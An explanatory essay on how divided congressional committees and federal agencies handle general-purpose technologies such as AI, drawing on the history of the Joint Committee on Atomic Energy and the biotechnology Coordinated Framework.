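# How legislatures and agencies divided by policy domain cope with general-purpose technologies

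## How the work is divided, and why some technologies do not fit

Legislatures and governments divide their work by subject. A parliament has separate committees for farming, taxation and defence, and the government has similar ministries or agencies. This lets a few people learn each field thoroughly, and everyone else knows whom to ask. It works badly for technologies used across many fields, which economists call general-purpose technologies. Electricity and computers are examples, and so is artificial intelligence (AI). A single AI model can answer a bank's customers, summarise a hospital's records and draft fraudulent letters. Many committees and agencies have jurisdiction over some uses of such a technology, but usually none covers them all.

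Political scientists and lawyers have studied this problem most closely in the United States, where committees hold unusual power over bills.

### Committees and referral

Congress has 20 standing committees in the House of Representatives and 16 in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2025). A standing committee is permanent and can write bills on a fixed set of subjects. Each chamber also has a few select committees, which it sets up for one subject, often temporarily and often without power to send bills to the full chamber. Four joint committees have members from both chambers and now mostly conduct studies or handle administrative tasks.

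A committee's jurisdiction is the set of subjects on which it may write bills. Rule X of the *Rules of the House of Representatives* lists each committee's subjects, which can be varied. The Agriculture Committee's include the dairy industry, rural electrification, and "human nutrition and home economics". Most of the list comes from 19th- and 20th-century precedents that Congress wrote down in 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral*.

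Even an old and simple subject is divided among several committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* gives the example of roads. The Transportation Committee handles building and repair, the Appropriations Committee handles annual funding, the Ways and Means Committee handles the use of general tax revenue, and the Energy and Commerce Committee handles car safety.

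When a member introduces a bill, the Speaker of the House must refer it to the committee or committees whose subjects it touches. In practice, the House Parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes these daily decisions on the Speaker's behalf. Since 1975 a bill may go to several committees, and since 1995 the Speaker has had to name one of them as primary, except in extraordinary circumstances. Each committee receives the whole text but may act only on the parts within its own subjects. In April 2026 the House sent the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) to its science committee as the lead and to six others, including those for agriculture, education and taxes. The bill cites provisions in fifteen titles (subject volumes) of the federal code.

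When the House sends a bill to five committees, usually only the primary committee can stop it outright. A committee can kill a bill by not acting on it, and because the Speaker rarely sets the primary committee a deadline, that committee can hold the bill until the two-year Congress ends and the bill lapses. The other four can hold the bill too, but once the primary committee has reported it (sent it back to the House with a recommendation), the Speaker usually sets a date after which they lose it automatically. They can therefore delay and bargain, but they can stop the bill outright only if the Speaker declines to set that date. The common claim that a bill sent to five committees can die in any of them fits the years from 1975 to 1983 better, before the House had any policy of naming a primary committee.

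Splitting a bill also means that no committee has the job of judging the whole, and deadlines don't solve that problem. Committees don't readily give up their parts, either. The Congressional Research Service's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* quotes a House chairman as saying, "Nobody in this institution gives up jurisdiction they believe is rightfully theirs."

The Senate normally avoids splitting a bill by sending it to one committee. According to *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* (Oleszek 2021), a bill goes to the committee whose subject predominates in the text, usually the subject with the most words, though any bill that raises revenue goes to the Finance Committee. As a result, a committee may handle matters it knows little about. For example, the Agriculture Committee handles forests on state and private land, and the Energy and Natural Resources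 Committee handles those on federal public land, so a bill to prevent forest fires belongs wholly to neither.

### How a committee acquires a new subject

Rule X settles the easy cases, but not bills on subjects that nobody had thought of when the House wrote it. The political scientist David King built his theory on these harder cases. His book *Turf Wars* (1997) argues against the view that jurisdictions stay fixed between occasional major reforms. Its evidence comes largely from his earlier article, *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions* (1994), which separates two sources of authority. "Statutory" jurisdiction is what the written rules list. "Common law" jurisdiction grows out of decisions about particular bills, much as judges' rulings build up law case by case.

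When a member introduces a bill on a subject that no rule clearly covers, the Parliamentarian must still refer it to a committee within a day. The Parliamentarian asks where the "weight of the bill" lies, which tends to favour the committee whose expertise comes closest. That choice then governs later bills on the same subject. "If you lose with the parliamentarians, you've lost forever," a former committee staff director told King. If the bill becomes law, the House presumes that amendments to the law belong to the same committee. Even a mistaken referral gives a committee jurisdiction if nobody corrects it.

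King's best illustration is how the House committee on commerce came to control health policy. The committee began with trade and shipping, so it received bills on the safety of navigation and, with them, bills on quarantine at seaports. In 1798 Congress, acting through this committee, created a Marine Hospital Service. Steamboats later brought boiler explosions, which killed 1,155 people on the western rivers between 1848 and 1852 alone, and the service put hospitals along the rivers where such disasters were likely. When yellow fever and cholera struck later in the century, the service was the only federal health body able to help. By 1900 the committee had jurisdiction over health in general, though the written rules did not reflect this until 1946.

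The modern committee grew in the same way. King examined its hearings from 1947 to 1990 and found bills on 133 issues that extended its territory, about three a year. Of these, 110 came up in connection with bills on subjects the committee already held. In 1947, just after the rules were rewritten, over 90 percent of its hearing activity (measured in printed pages) concerned subjects on the written list; by 1974 more than a third concerned subjects not on it. King chose this committee because it had the greatest reputation for expansion, so the figures show that jurisdictions can move, but not how fast an ordinary committee's jurisdiction does.

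Members draft bills with jurisdiction in mind. In de Figueiredo's model (*Committee Jurisdiction, Congressional Behavior and Policy Outcomes*, 2011), a member may propose something other than the policy he or she most wants in order to win jurisdiction.

This makes the major committee reforms look less significant. The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 cut the House's standing committees to 19, from 48 by King's count or 44 by the House's own, but it mostly followed existing ties. Of the 15 pairs of old committees with the most members in common, 10 ended up in the same new committee. King (2003), in *Statement by Professor David C. King*, told a House panel that a majority will almost never vote for a significant change in its own committees' powers and that reforms mostly write down what has already happened, so the trick is "to stealthily become the status quo."

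If King is right, the first few bills on a new technology determine which House committees handle it, without the House ever deciding the question directly. Each bill resembles an older subject. A bill on computer crime looks like criminal law, and one on computers in schools looks like education. This process suits a subject closely related to one existing field, as car safety was, but it splits a subject related to many fields among many committees.

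### Why several agencies get the same power

An agency has only the powers that statutes give it, so the boundaries between committees carry over to agencies. For example, fifteen federal agencies have a role in food safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets standards for nearly all food except meat, poultry and processed eggs, which the Department of Agriculture regulates, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits pesticide residues.

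*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi 2012) collects explanations for such arrangements, some of which concern self-interest. Each committee wants "its" agency to have a share, because members can then steer benefits to their voters, take credit for successes and blame the other agency for failures. In 2009 the chairman of the House Agriculture Committee insisted that a climate bill let the Department of Agriculture, rather than EPA, certify farmers' emission cuts.

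Lawmakers may also split a job between agencies to reach a deal. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president must agree on who will regulate car emissions. One agency cares most about clean air and another about the car industry. Either agency alone would choose a policy that at least one of the three negotiators could not accept. If the agencies share the job, the policy will probably fall somewhere in between, and all three can accept the deal. Freeman and Rossi point out that this compromise isn't guaranteed, but the prospect of it could explain why lawmakers take the chance.

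Congress may also give two agencies overlapping authority because it wants the expertise of both. Other overlaps are unplanned, as when EPA gained power over greenhouse gases from cars because in 2007 the Supreme Court read an old statute to cover them. That power overlapped with the highway safety agency's existing control of fuel economy.

Freeman and Rossi do not claim to know which explanation fits which case, but the answer matters for any remedy, because members who created an overlap to serve their voters will resist attempts to fix it, while those who created one by accident may welcome help.

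Freeman and Rossi doubt the obvious remedy, which is to merge the agencies. Congress rarely manages it, and the president cannot do it alone on a large scale. A merger may also just move the disputes inside the new agency. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security to combine work that more than forty agencies had shared, but disputes over who handled drug trafficking continued. Freeman and Rossi also think some overlap is worth keeping in case one agency fails, though Biber, in *The More the Merrier*, a reply to their article, cautions that its value depends on the agencies, the subject and the politics.

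### Four tools of coordination

If the agencies stay separate, something has to align them, and Freeman and Rossi sort the means into four groups.

The mildest is a duty to consult, which requires an agency to ask another for its views before it acts. The strength of the duty varies. In deciding whether to register a pesticide, EPA "may consult" other agencies, which adds little to what it could do anyway. When EPA writes rules on pesticides, it must publish the Department of Agriculture's comments and its own responses, if the comments arrive in time. The federal energy regulator must accept other agencies' recommendations on a dam licence unless it finds that they conflict with its legal duties. In the strongest case, the Interior Department cannot issue rules on coal-mining waste until EPA agrees, which gives EPA a veto.

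Agencies can also sign a written agreement, usually called a memorandum of understanding, that records who will do what and how they will share information. Under one from 1954, either the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission, but normally not both, takes action against a company over its advertising of prescription drugs. Courts generally will not enforce such agreements, and agencies can let them lapse into dead paper. In 2005 Congress, tired of delays, told the Department of Energy to coordinate permits for power lines across federal land. Nine agencies signed an agreement in 2006, and applicants went on trudging from one agency to the next. In 2009 the agencies had to negotiate another, with timetables, a single record and different lead agencies. (A lead agency has primary responsibility for a matter that several share.)

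In a joint rule, two or more agencies write one regulation together, as EPA and the highway safety agency did for cars. A joint rule binds the agencies more tightly than an agreement does, and it is more visible and easier to enforce in court.

The last tool is direction by the president, who can set up White House councils and task forces and have staff review agencies' rules. A White House office is a coordinator if it aligns other agencies' work without taking over their legal powers. Freeman and Rossi suspect that written agreements often need a coordinator's support, especially when the agencies are reluctant. The president can push agencies to cooperate but cannot rewrite the statutes that divide the work among them.

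None of the four tools settles how much agencies' authority should overlap. *How to Improve Allocations of Regulatory Authority*, an article in The Regulatory Review by the legal scholars who proposed the framework, argues that policymakers conflate three choices: whether authority sits in one place or many, whether agencies' powers overlap, and whether the agencies must coordinate. It adds that an arrangement that suits one task, such as financing a programme, may not suit another, such as issuing permits or enforcing the rules.

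### General-purpose technologies and four ways to fail

*General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?* (1995), by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, defines a general-purpose technology as one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. Steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors are the usual examples. General-purpose AI, meaning an AI model that can do many tasks and that firms can build into many products, may also qualify.

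Each part of the definition creates a problem for a government organised by subject. The technology spreads, so many bodies can claim authority over it. It improves, so a law that fits this year's version may not fit the next. Its users keep inventing things with it, so the harm appears in banking or medicine while part of the cause lies with the technology's maker, whom the banking and medical regulators may have no power to question.

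An imaginary company sells access to one chatbot. A bank uses it to answer customers, a hospital uses it to summarise patients' notes, and a criminal uses it to write messages that appear to come from the bank.

A gap is a harm or activity that no government body has the authority, or the will, to deal with. Banking supervisors can examine the bank, health regulators can examine the hospital, and the police can arrest the criminal. But it may be no one's job to find out whether the company checked, before selling the chatbot, how much it would help a fraudster.

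Duplication occurs when two or more bodies do the same task or ask the same firm for the same thing. The banking supervisor and the health regulator both want to know how often the chatbot invents facts and who can read its conversations. The company fills in two long questionnaires, and two sets of officials separately learn the same subject.

Rules conflict when a firm cannot obey one without breaking another. For example, a banking supervisor might require chatbots to explain common scams to customers in detail, while an anti-fraud law forbids chatbots to describe how scams work. Each rule is sensible by itself, but the company has one model, which may give a criminal the same explanation it gives a worried bank customer.

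The fourth failure is that no decision gets made. For example, a member introduces a bill to require tests before release, the committees on banking, health and crime all want a part of it, and the Congress ends with the bill still in committee. Unlike in a gap, people with the power to act have been given the question, but they do not decide it. A common cause is a turf fight, which is a dispute over who has authority rather than what the policy should be, but committees can also deadlock over the policy itself.

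Fixing one of these problems can cause another. Giving two regulators power over the company closes the gap but may lead them to duplicate each other's work. Requiring each to get the other's consent prevents conflicting rules but lets either one block any decision.

Climate change is a problem rather than a technology, but it raises many of the same difficulties. Its causes run through power stations, cars, farms and buildings, and so through the same committees and ministries that now find AI in their fields. Governments have also been trying remedies for longer, including special committees and whole new ministries. However, emissions are easier to divide among ministries than the harms of AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it, so a coordinator can add up a country's emissions and give each ministry a share to cut. AI's harms, such as a wrong answer in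 a hospital or a forged bank letter, have no common unit that would allow this.

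## Atomic energy, 1946 to 1977: one joint committee and one agency

To avoid dividing authority over atomic energy, the United States gave it to one agency and one congressional committee after the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the country's nuclear programme and, from the mid-1950s, licensed private reactors. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wrote nearly all the atomic energy laws. As a result, Congress had few disputes over jurisdiction in this area. But the committee and the Commission both wanted nuclear power to grow, and people who doubted its safety had no other committee to turn to.

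### A fight over referral

Atomic energy nearly became a military subject in the way King describes, through the referral of an early bill. In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, allies of President Truman introduced a bill, drafted by the War Department, that would have put the technology largely under military control. The House sent it to its Military Affairs Committee. Several senators objected to doing the same because it would suggest that atomic energy was only for war. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 history of the joint committee, describes how the Senate resolved the dispute by setting up a special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term senator, who held hearings and wrote a rival bill that put civilians in charge. Truman meanwhile dropped the War Department's bill, which gave the president too little power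 to remove the officials who would run the programme.

McMahon's bill became the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. It created a five-member Commission and gave it ownership of all fissionable material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can release energy in a chain reaction) and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. The Act also created the Joint Committee, with nine senators and nine representatives, and allowed no more than five members from each chamber to belong to the same party.

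Members of Congress barely debated the joint committee. Many disliked what Representative Clare Boothe Luce called the Commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers", and the Congressional Research Service suggests that this dislike made them more willing to accept a strong overseer. Congress also had a wartime precedent, since the chairmen of four committees had privately approved the money for the bomb, and officials had hidden that money in other agencies' budgets.

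### Why the committee was strong

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills to the floor of both chambers, unlike any other permanent joint committee in modern times. The Atomic Energy Act required the House and Senate to refer to it every bill "relating primarily to" the Atomic Energy Commission or atomic energy, so the House Parliamentarian had little discretion over where to send these bills and other committees had little basis for claiming them. The Commission also had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so members could learn of plans while there was still time to change them.

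A bill normally goes through one committee in each chamber, and a conference of members from both chambers then settles the differences between the two texts. The Joint Committee instead wrote a single text and sent identical reports to the House and the Senate. Between 1958 and 1977, only four of the annual bills authorising the Commission's work needed a conference, and the members who attended came from the Joint Committee.

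Secrecy added to its power. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had. He found out after joining the Joint Committee in 1971. The committee also had about twenty staff, when the law limited most committees to ten. From 1951 the Commission had to lay certain decisions before it for thirty days, beginning with any plan to share secret data with other countries, which gave the committee a chance to block them. (The Supreme Court ruled such "legislative vetoes" unconstitutional in 1983.)

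The committee took a few years to use these powers. In a 1961 study, Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal found it fairly passive until late 1949. By the late 1950s it was helping to run the programme. In 1958 the committee's senators approved John McCone as the Commission's chairman only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to manage the agency. Only the two Appropriations Committees, which controlled the money, kept real influence of their own, and relations with the House Appropriations Committee were "stormy".

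### The insurance law of 1957

A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 opened the technology to private companies and left the Commission with three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, concludes that these jobs were incompatible within one agency.

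In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build an advanced reactor within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's panel of outside experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the Commission was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House hearing that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The next day another commissioner revealed the experts' doubts. The Joint Committee asked for the panel's report but refused the Commission's condition that members keep it confidential. In August the Commission voted three to one to issue a conditional permit.

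Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, asked his staff whether separate agencies should handle regulation and promotion. They advised against a split for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Instead they proposed writing the expert panel into law, publishing its reports on licence applications, and holding a public hearing on every reactor. The Commission opposed all three changes.

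Anderson got the three safety changes through by attaching them to an insurance bill the Commission wanted. Electricity companies did not want to run reactors without insurance against a disaster, and private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. General Electric told the committee it would stop work on a plant already under construction unless Congress acted. Anderson and Representative Melvin Price wrote a bill under which the government would cover another $500 million, a figure Anderson chose rather arbitrarily to avoid giving the industry a "blank check". He then added the safety changes, which the Commission accepted rather than risk losing the insurance. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in August 1957, a year after the Detroit permit.

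The Joint Committee could make this trade because it controlled both insurance and reactor safety. Two committees, each responsible for one of those subjects, would have found it harder. Walker and Wellock call the Act "largely promotional in motivation", and the Joint Committee was pressing the Commission to move faster. In 1956 two of the committee's Democrats, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, had introduced a bill to make the Commission build six pilot plants itself, but Congress narrowly rejected it.

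### Critics with nowhere else to go

Electricity companies ordered few reactors until the mid-1960s and then ordered dozens. Between 1965 and 1970 the Commission's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 percent, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated model of a reactor core. If a pipe breaks, the emergency system is meant to flood the core with water before the fuel melts. In the tests, about 90 percent of the water flowed out through the break. The model differed from a real reactor in size and design, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail, but they cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict how an accident would unfold. The Commission was seeking President Nixon's support for a new type of reactor and feared that publicity would strengthen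 its critics. It tried to keep the results quiet and withheld information about them even from the Joint Committee. The Commission had a duty to keep the committee informed, but the committee could enforce that duty only when it knew there was something to ask about.

Another dispute concerned heat. Power stations take in river or lake water for cooling and return it 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, which can harm fish. When critics asked the Commission to limit this, it replied that the 1954 Act covered only radiation, and the courts agreed. Some members of Congress introduced bills to give it the authority. The Commission opposed them unless coal and oil plants had to meet the same conditions, because it feared putting nuclear power at a disadvantage. Congress eventually passed a law that covered most of those plants too. The most unified arrangement that Congress had ever made for a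 technology left this gap because the Commission had authority over nuclear power, while warm water was a problem of power stations generally.

Critics who wanted stricter rules had few ways to get them through Congress, because the Joint Committee handled the bills and its members mostly shared the Commission's aims. So the critics went to the press, the states and the courts. In 1969 Minnesota told one plant to keep its radioactive releases to about 3 percent of what the Commission allowed. In 1971 environmentalists sued over a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, arguing that the Commission was evading a new law that required agencies to consider the environmental effects of their work. The federal appeals court agreed, ruling that the Commission's "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act". The Commission's new chairman, James Schlesinger, decided not to appeal, and told the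 industry not to expect the agency to fight its political battles.

### The split and the abolition

On 11 October 1974 President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which abolished the Commission. Its two successors started in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories and the development work, and in 1977 became part of the new Department of Energy.

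According to a congressional committee report in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the bill was meant to bring together the government's "fragmented and uncoordinated" energy research and to improve nuclear regulation. Congress thus separated the regulator from the promoter while merging nuclear research with research on other kinds of energy.

The split removed the conflict of 1956, when the officials judging a reactor's safety also needed it built to show that their programme was succeeding. The NRC (2014) also credits the split with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry", but that is the agency's judgment of its own founding and a poor guide to whether reactors became safer. The division remains today. The Department of Energy (2025) leads federal research on energy technologies, and companies need the NRC's approval on safety.

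The Joint Committee was losing influence at the same time. In 1973 the Commission's chairman, Dixie Lee Ray, reorganised its staff without the approval that the Joint Committee had always insisted on. Some of the committee's members had begun to question its commitment to nuclear power. In October 1974, three days before Ford signed the Act, the House voted 203 to 165 for a plan that let its Interior Committee review civilian nuclear programmes.

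Environmentalists had campaigned for this plan against a rival proposal for reorganising the House. According to the League of Conservation Voters' *1974 Scorecard Vote* (1974), they expected a second committee to examine the hazards more broadly and objectively. The League says the rival proposal left the Joint Committee's jurisdiction whole, but the Congressional Research Service reports that earlier that year the panel behind the proposal had recommended removing civilian nuclear power from it. Environmentalists also objected that the rival proposal would have put health, the environment and energy production under one committee, which large energy companies could have dominated more easily than several.

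In 1976 Common Cause, an advocacy group, called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". In January 1977 the House's Democratic majority stripped it of its powers, and *Public Law 95-110* (1977) abolished it that September. The law transferred the Joint Committee's files to the committees that now had jurisdiction, with duplicate copies where more than one could claim them. Officials still had a duty to keep Congress "fully and currently informed", but they now owed it to several committees.

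### Defenders, critics and the charge of capture

The committee's defenders point to its expertise, its secrecy and its speed. Members could join without giving up another committee seat, few left, and they came to know a technical subject well. The executive trusted them with secrets that it kept from other senior members of Congress. Admirers credit the committee with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals. Green and Rosenthal thought that under ordinary committees the country would almost certainly have spent less on atomic energy and had less advanced technology.

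This evidence shows that the committee was good at getting things built, but we can learn much less from it about how well the committee protected the public. Critics regarded some of the committee's strengths as faults. Congress saw one proposal instead of two or more, and the committee and the executive settled many important questions privately. By 1974 many members of Congress felt poorly informed about nuclear weapons, and a bill that year required the committee to report to them annually. Representative Craig Hosmer, a member of the committee, had complained in 1960 that nobody quite knew which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the Commission.

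Scholars call a body captured when it comes to serve the industry it should oversee. The term fits the Joint Committee only in part, because its members were enthusiastic about nuclear power before there was an industry to capture them. In 1956 many of them wanted reactors sooner than companies were willing to build them. The law also required the Commission to encourage nuclear power. Tighter lobbying rules would not have changed any of this. A second committee with different priorities might have, and it could have given critics a hearing before they went to court, but Congress would have acted more slowly than it did on the Price-Anderson Act.

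### What carried over

In 2004 the national commission on the September 2001 attacks suggested a joint committee on intelligence modeled on the atomic committee, but Congress did not create one. The Congressional Research Service noted that the House and Senate intelligence committees already had a right to be "fully and currently informed", in the same words as the 1946 Act, yet the national commission considered their oversight dysfunctional. The atomic committee's power therefore depended on determined members, an executive that gave way, and colleagues who knew little about the subject and left it to the experts, as well as on its statute. The committee also never had to work while different parties controlled the House and the Senate. In Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004), a senior Senate aide doubted that it had been very effective, though the aide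 was arguing against a new joint committee.

The lesson about separating regulation from promotion applies more easily to other cases because it does not depend on secrecy or the personalities of the 1950s. Any government that asks one office both to promote an industry and to judge its safety creates the same conflict.

Other conditions were specific to atomic energy. It began as a government monopoly, so the Commission owned the dangerous material and knew where it was. Even after 1954 a company needed a licence to build a reactor, and in 1962 the country had only 14 in operation or under construction. In 1945 *Newsweek* had reported predictions of atomic cars, aeroplanes and heated clothing. These would have brought the technology before many more committees, but none came into general use. The main uses remained weapons and power stations, and the joint committee's eighteen members could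 follow both. There are now proposals for a joint committee on AI, but private companies develop and sell that technology, and its users already include the banks, hospitals and schools that other committees oversee.

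## Biotechnology since 1986: three agencies share one technology by product

The United States treated biotechnology in almost the opposite way to atomic energy. Congress created no new agency or special committee for it, and a 1986 White House policy, the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, left genetic engineering to the agencies that already regulated the products made with it. Under this arrangement, which is still in force, pesticide experts judge engineered pesticides and food experts judge engineered foods. Some products fit none of the older laws well, however, and others fit several.

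### A policy instead of a law

In the early 1970s scientists learned to cut DNA out of one species and join it to the DNA of another. Some were worried enough to call for a pause in certain experiments, and in 1975 more than a hundred scientists, lawyers and journalists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. A year later the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded, mostly about keeping organisms inside the laboratory. By the early 1980s companies wanted to test engineered organisms outdoors, and the government had no common framework for judging the effects.

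The White House science office responded with the Coordinated Framework. *A call for congressional action* (Buchman and Kovak, 2025) explains that the framework is an interpretation of how existing statutes apply, not a statute itself. The FDA covers food and drugs. EPA covers pesticides and, under a law on industrial chemicals, new microbes. The Department of Agriculture covers organisms that might harm plants. Regulators are supposed to judge the risks of the finished product, not the method that produced it, so a tomato with an engineered trait should get the same scrutiny as an ordinary tomato that carries the same risk.

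Maize that makes its own insecticide shows the arrangement working as its designers intended, with each of the three agencies reviewing a different question. The Department of Agriculture assesses whether the plant could become a pest in the field, the EPA examines the insecticide, and the FDA consults with the developer about food safety. Between 1995 and 2024, the FDA completed consultations on 81 insect-resistant crops and 99 crops that tolerate weedkiller. Buchman and Kovak complain that the FDA never did much to shorten the process for crops similar to ones it had already reviewed.

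The White House has updated the Framework twice. In 1992 it affirmed that existing laws were sufficient and told agencies to regulate only where a risk was unreasonable. The 2017 update aimed to clarify procedures and involve the public more. Neither update moved significant responsibility from one agency to another.

### A salmon, a mosquito and an edited plant

The AquAdvantage salmon is an Atlantic salmon with a growth-hormone gene from a Chinook salmon, and it reaches market size in about half the usual time. No federal law dealt with engineered animals. The FDA decided that the inserted DNA was a "new animal drug" because it changes how the animal's body works. The company, AquaBounty, therefore had to meet requirements written for veterinary medicines, a process it began in the mid-1990s. The FDA published guidance explaining its reading of the law only in 2009 and approved the fish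 in November 2015.

A month later Congress used a spending law to keep the salmon off the market until the FDA published labelling guidelines. In 2016 Congress made the Department of Agriculture responsible for labelling engineered food. The department did not issue its standard until December 2018, and the FDA lifted its import restrictions in March 2019. In 2020 a federal court ruled that the FDA had not properly examined what would happen if the fish escaped and established themselves in the wild, but left the approval in place. AquaBounty sold its first salmon in the United States in 2021 and stopped farming fish at the end of 2024.

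Divided authority explains only part of this delay, chiefly the wait for a label. For most of the twenty years before the approval, a single agency had the application. Public opposition and the poor fit between the product and the law probably mattered more. A law on animal drugs leads officials to ask whether a treatment is safe and effective, but the court faulted the FDA on a question about wild fish.

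The slow approval of animals led to a dispute over jurisdiction. In December 2020 the Department of Agriculture proposed to take over most of the regulation of engineered farm animals. The following month, just before President Trump's first term ended, a senior health official signed an agreement to that effect despite public objections from the FDA commissioner. The next administration did not carry it out. In October 2021 almost two-thirds of the House Agriculture Committee wrote to both agencies that the system was "not conducive to the timely adoption" of genetic improvements in animals, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bipartisan US House members voice support for streamlining agricultural biotechnology regulations* (2021). The members counted two approvals of animals for farming in 25 years.

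The question of which agency was responsible mattered much more for the mosquito. Oxitec, a British company, engineered males of *Aedes aegypti*, a mosquito that spreads dengue, so that their offspring die before adulthood. When released males mate with wild females, the population falls. After a dengue outbreak in the Florida Keys in 2009 and 2010, local mosquito-control officials wanted a trial. The Department of Agriculture concluded in 2011 that the insect was outside its authority. The FDA treated it as another animal drug, and in August 2016 found that a trial would have no significant effect on the environment.

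In October 2017 the FDA completed guidance under which EPA regulates mosquito products meant to reduce the number of mosquitoes, while the FDA keeps those meant to prevent disease. The regulator thus depends on the purpose the maker states. The government had spent about six years on Oxitec's application before settling which agency should decide it. Oxitec then had to apply to EPA, which approved a trial of a newer strain in 2020, and the company released its first mosquitoes in the Keys in 2021. Local opposition had also been an obstacle, since residents near the original site voted against a trial in November 2016.

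Gene editing raised a different difficulty because tools such as CRISPR, first used for editing in 2012, can change DNA at a chosen point without leaving in any from another species. The Department of Agriculture's 1987 rules applied to plants that might be pests, in practice often because the developer had used DNA from a plant pest, but an edited plant might contain no such DNA. In April 2016 the department told a Pennsylvania State University scientist that a mushroom edited to brown more slowly did not need its approval. This was a gap in regulation only if the mushroom posed a risk that an ordinary one did not, and the department had no occasion under its rules to find out.

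Each agency then adapted on its own schedule. The Department of Agriculture finished its revised rule, SECURE, in 2020, exempting some edited plants that breeders could have produced by conventional means. EPA issued a rule on plants edited to make their own pesticides in 2023, and the FDA issued guidance on food from edited plants in 2024. In December 2024, a federal court struck down the SECURE rule after farm and environmental groups sued. The department went back to its older rules, so any company that had planned around all three new policies could no longer rely on one of them.

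Duplication is easiest to see with engineered microbes for farms. As Buchman and Kovak describe, the Department of Agriculture may review a microbe because it could affect plant health, and EPA's pesticide office may review it because it kills pests. Another EPA office reviews new strains that could reach the environment, and the FDA may review by-products that go into food or animal feed. Two of these four reviewers are already within the EPA, so merging the three agencies would not by itself give a company a single reviewer.

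### The case for dividing by product

The arrangement was quick to set up because it needed no vote in Congress, and it used staff who already knew the subject. Someone who has spent years studying how pesticides affect bees is well placed to judge a plant that makes a pesticide. Dividing the work by product also avoids treating genetic engineering as dangerous in itself, which would subject harmless products to heavy scrutiny and let risky ones made by older methods escape it. Governments that leave AI to each sector's existing regulators rely on much the same reasoning.

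Buchman and Kovak want substantial changes to the Framework, but they find that the three agencies have adapted their statutes "reasonably effectively" to a wide range of products and have coordinated exceptionally well in recent years.

Critics mainly object that old statutes cannot be extended to new products indefinitely. One example is the gene drive, an engineered stretch of DNA that passes to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of about half, so it can spread through a wild population. A gene drive in a wild animal may be intended as neither food nor medicine, and it might cross state and national borders. An agency may be able to regulate it under some existing definition, as the FDA did with genetically engineered salmon, but that definition then affects which risks officials examine. Nobody has the job of noticing such products early and telling Congress that the law needs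 to change.

Critics disagree, however, about what is wrong. Buchman works for Novonesis, a biotechnology company, and Kovak for the Breakthrough Institute, which favours technological answers to environmental problems. They want agencies to exempt low-risk products. The groups that sued over the SECURE rule thought the Department of Agriculture had exempted too much. Better coordination could save companies from sending similar data to several offices, but it would not settle how much data the government should demand.

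### Which committees took up biotechnology

Congress did not have to vote on the Framework, but its committees still had to decide how much attention to give the technology. *Structure and Opportunity* (Sheingate, 2006) examined 30 years of congressional hearings on biotechnology to find out how committees' jurisdictions affected that attention. Committees with broad jurisdictions were more active than those with narrow ones, but the effect varied widely, even within one policy area. The 2005 conference version of the study found the strongest effect in biomedical research, on issues such as stem cells, cloning and access to genetic information.

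Sheingate argues that attention depends on how well an issue fits the committee system. Cloning, for instance, raises questions about medicine, research funding and commerce, so a committee that handles several of these has more than one reason to hold a hearing. The approval of a new kind of maize gives most committees outside agriculture fewer reasons to hold one. King followed a single committee as its jurisdiction grew, while Sheingate compared committees and found that a broad jurisdiction was an advantage more generally. But a hearing shows only that members took an interest. A committee can hold one without a bill to act on, and after 30 years of hearings the Framework still had no statute of its own.

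Recent hearings follow a similar pattern. In December 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which describes its jurisdiction as the broadest of any policy-writing committee, examined the risks of combining AI with biology (*O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, 2025). In September 2026 a science subcommittee held a hearing on innovation and biosecurity. Its parent committee had been asking agencies about gaps in oversight and what new powers they needed, Legis1 reports.

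### The proposed coordination office

In 1985 the White House set up the Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee, made up of senior staff from the three regulators and the two main agencies that funded research. It was to share information, make reviews more consistent and look for gaps in scientific knowledge. When EPA proposed rules for engineered microbes, the other agencies objected and asked the White House budget office to block them. The committee had no statutory authority to settle the dispute, and by 1989 it had stopped functioning. EPA did not finish its microbe rules until 1997.

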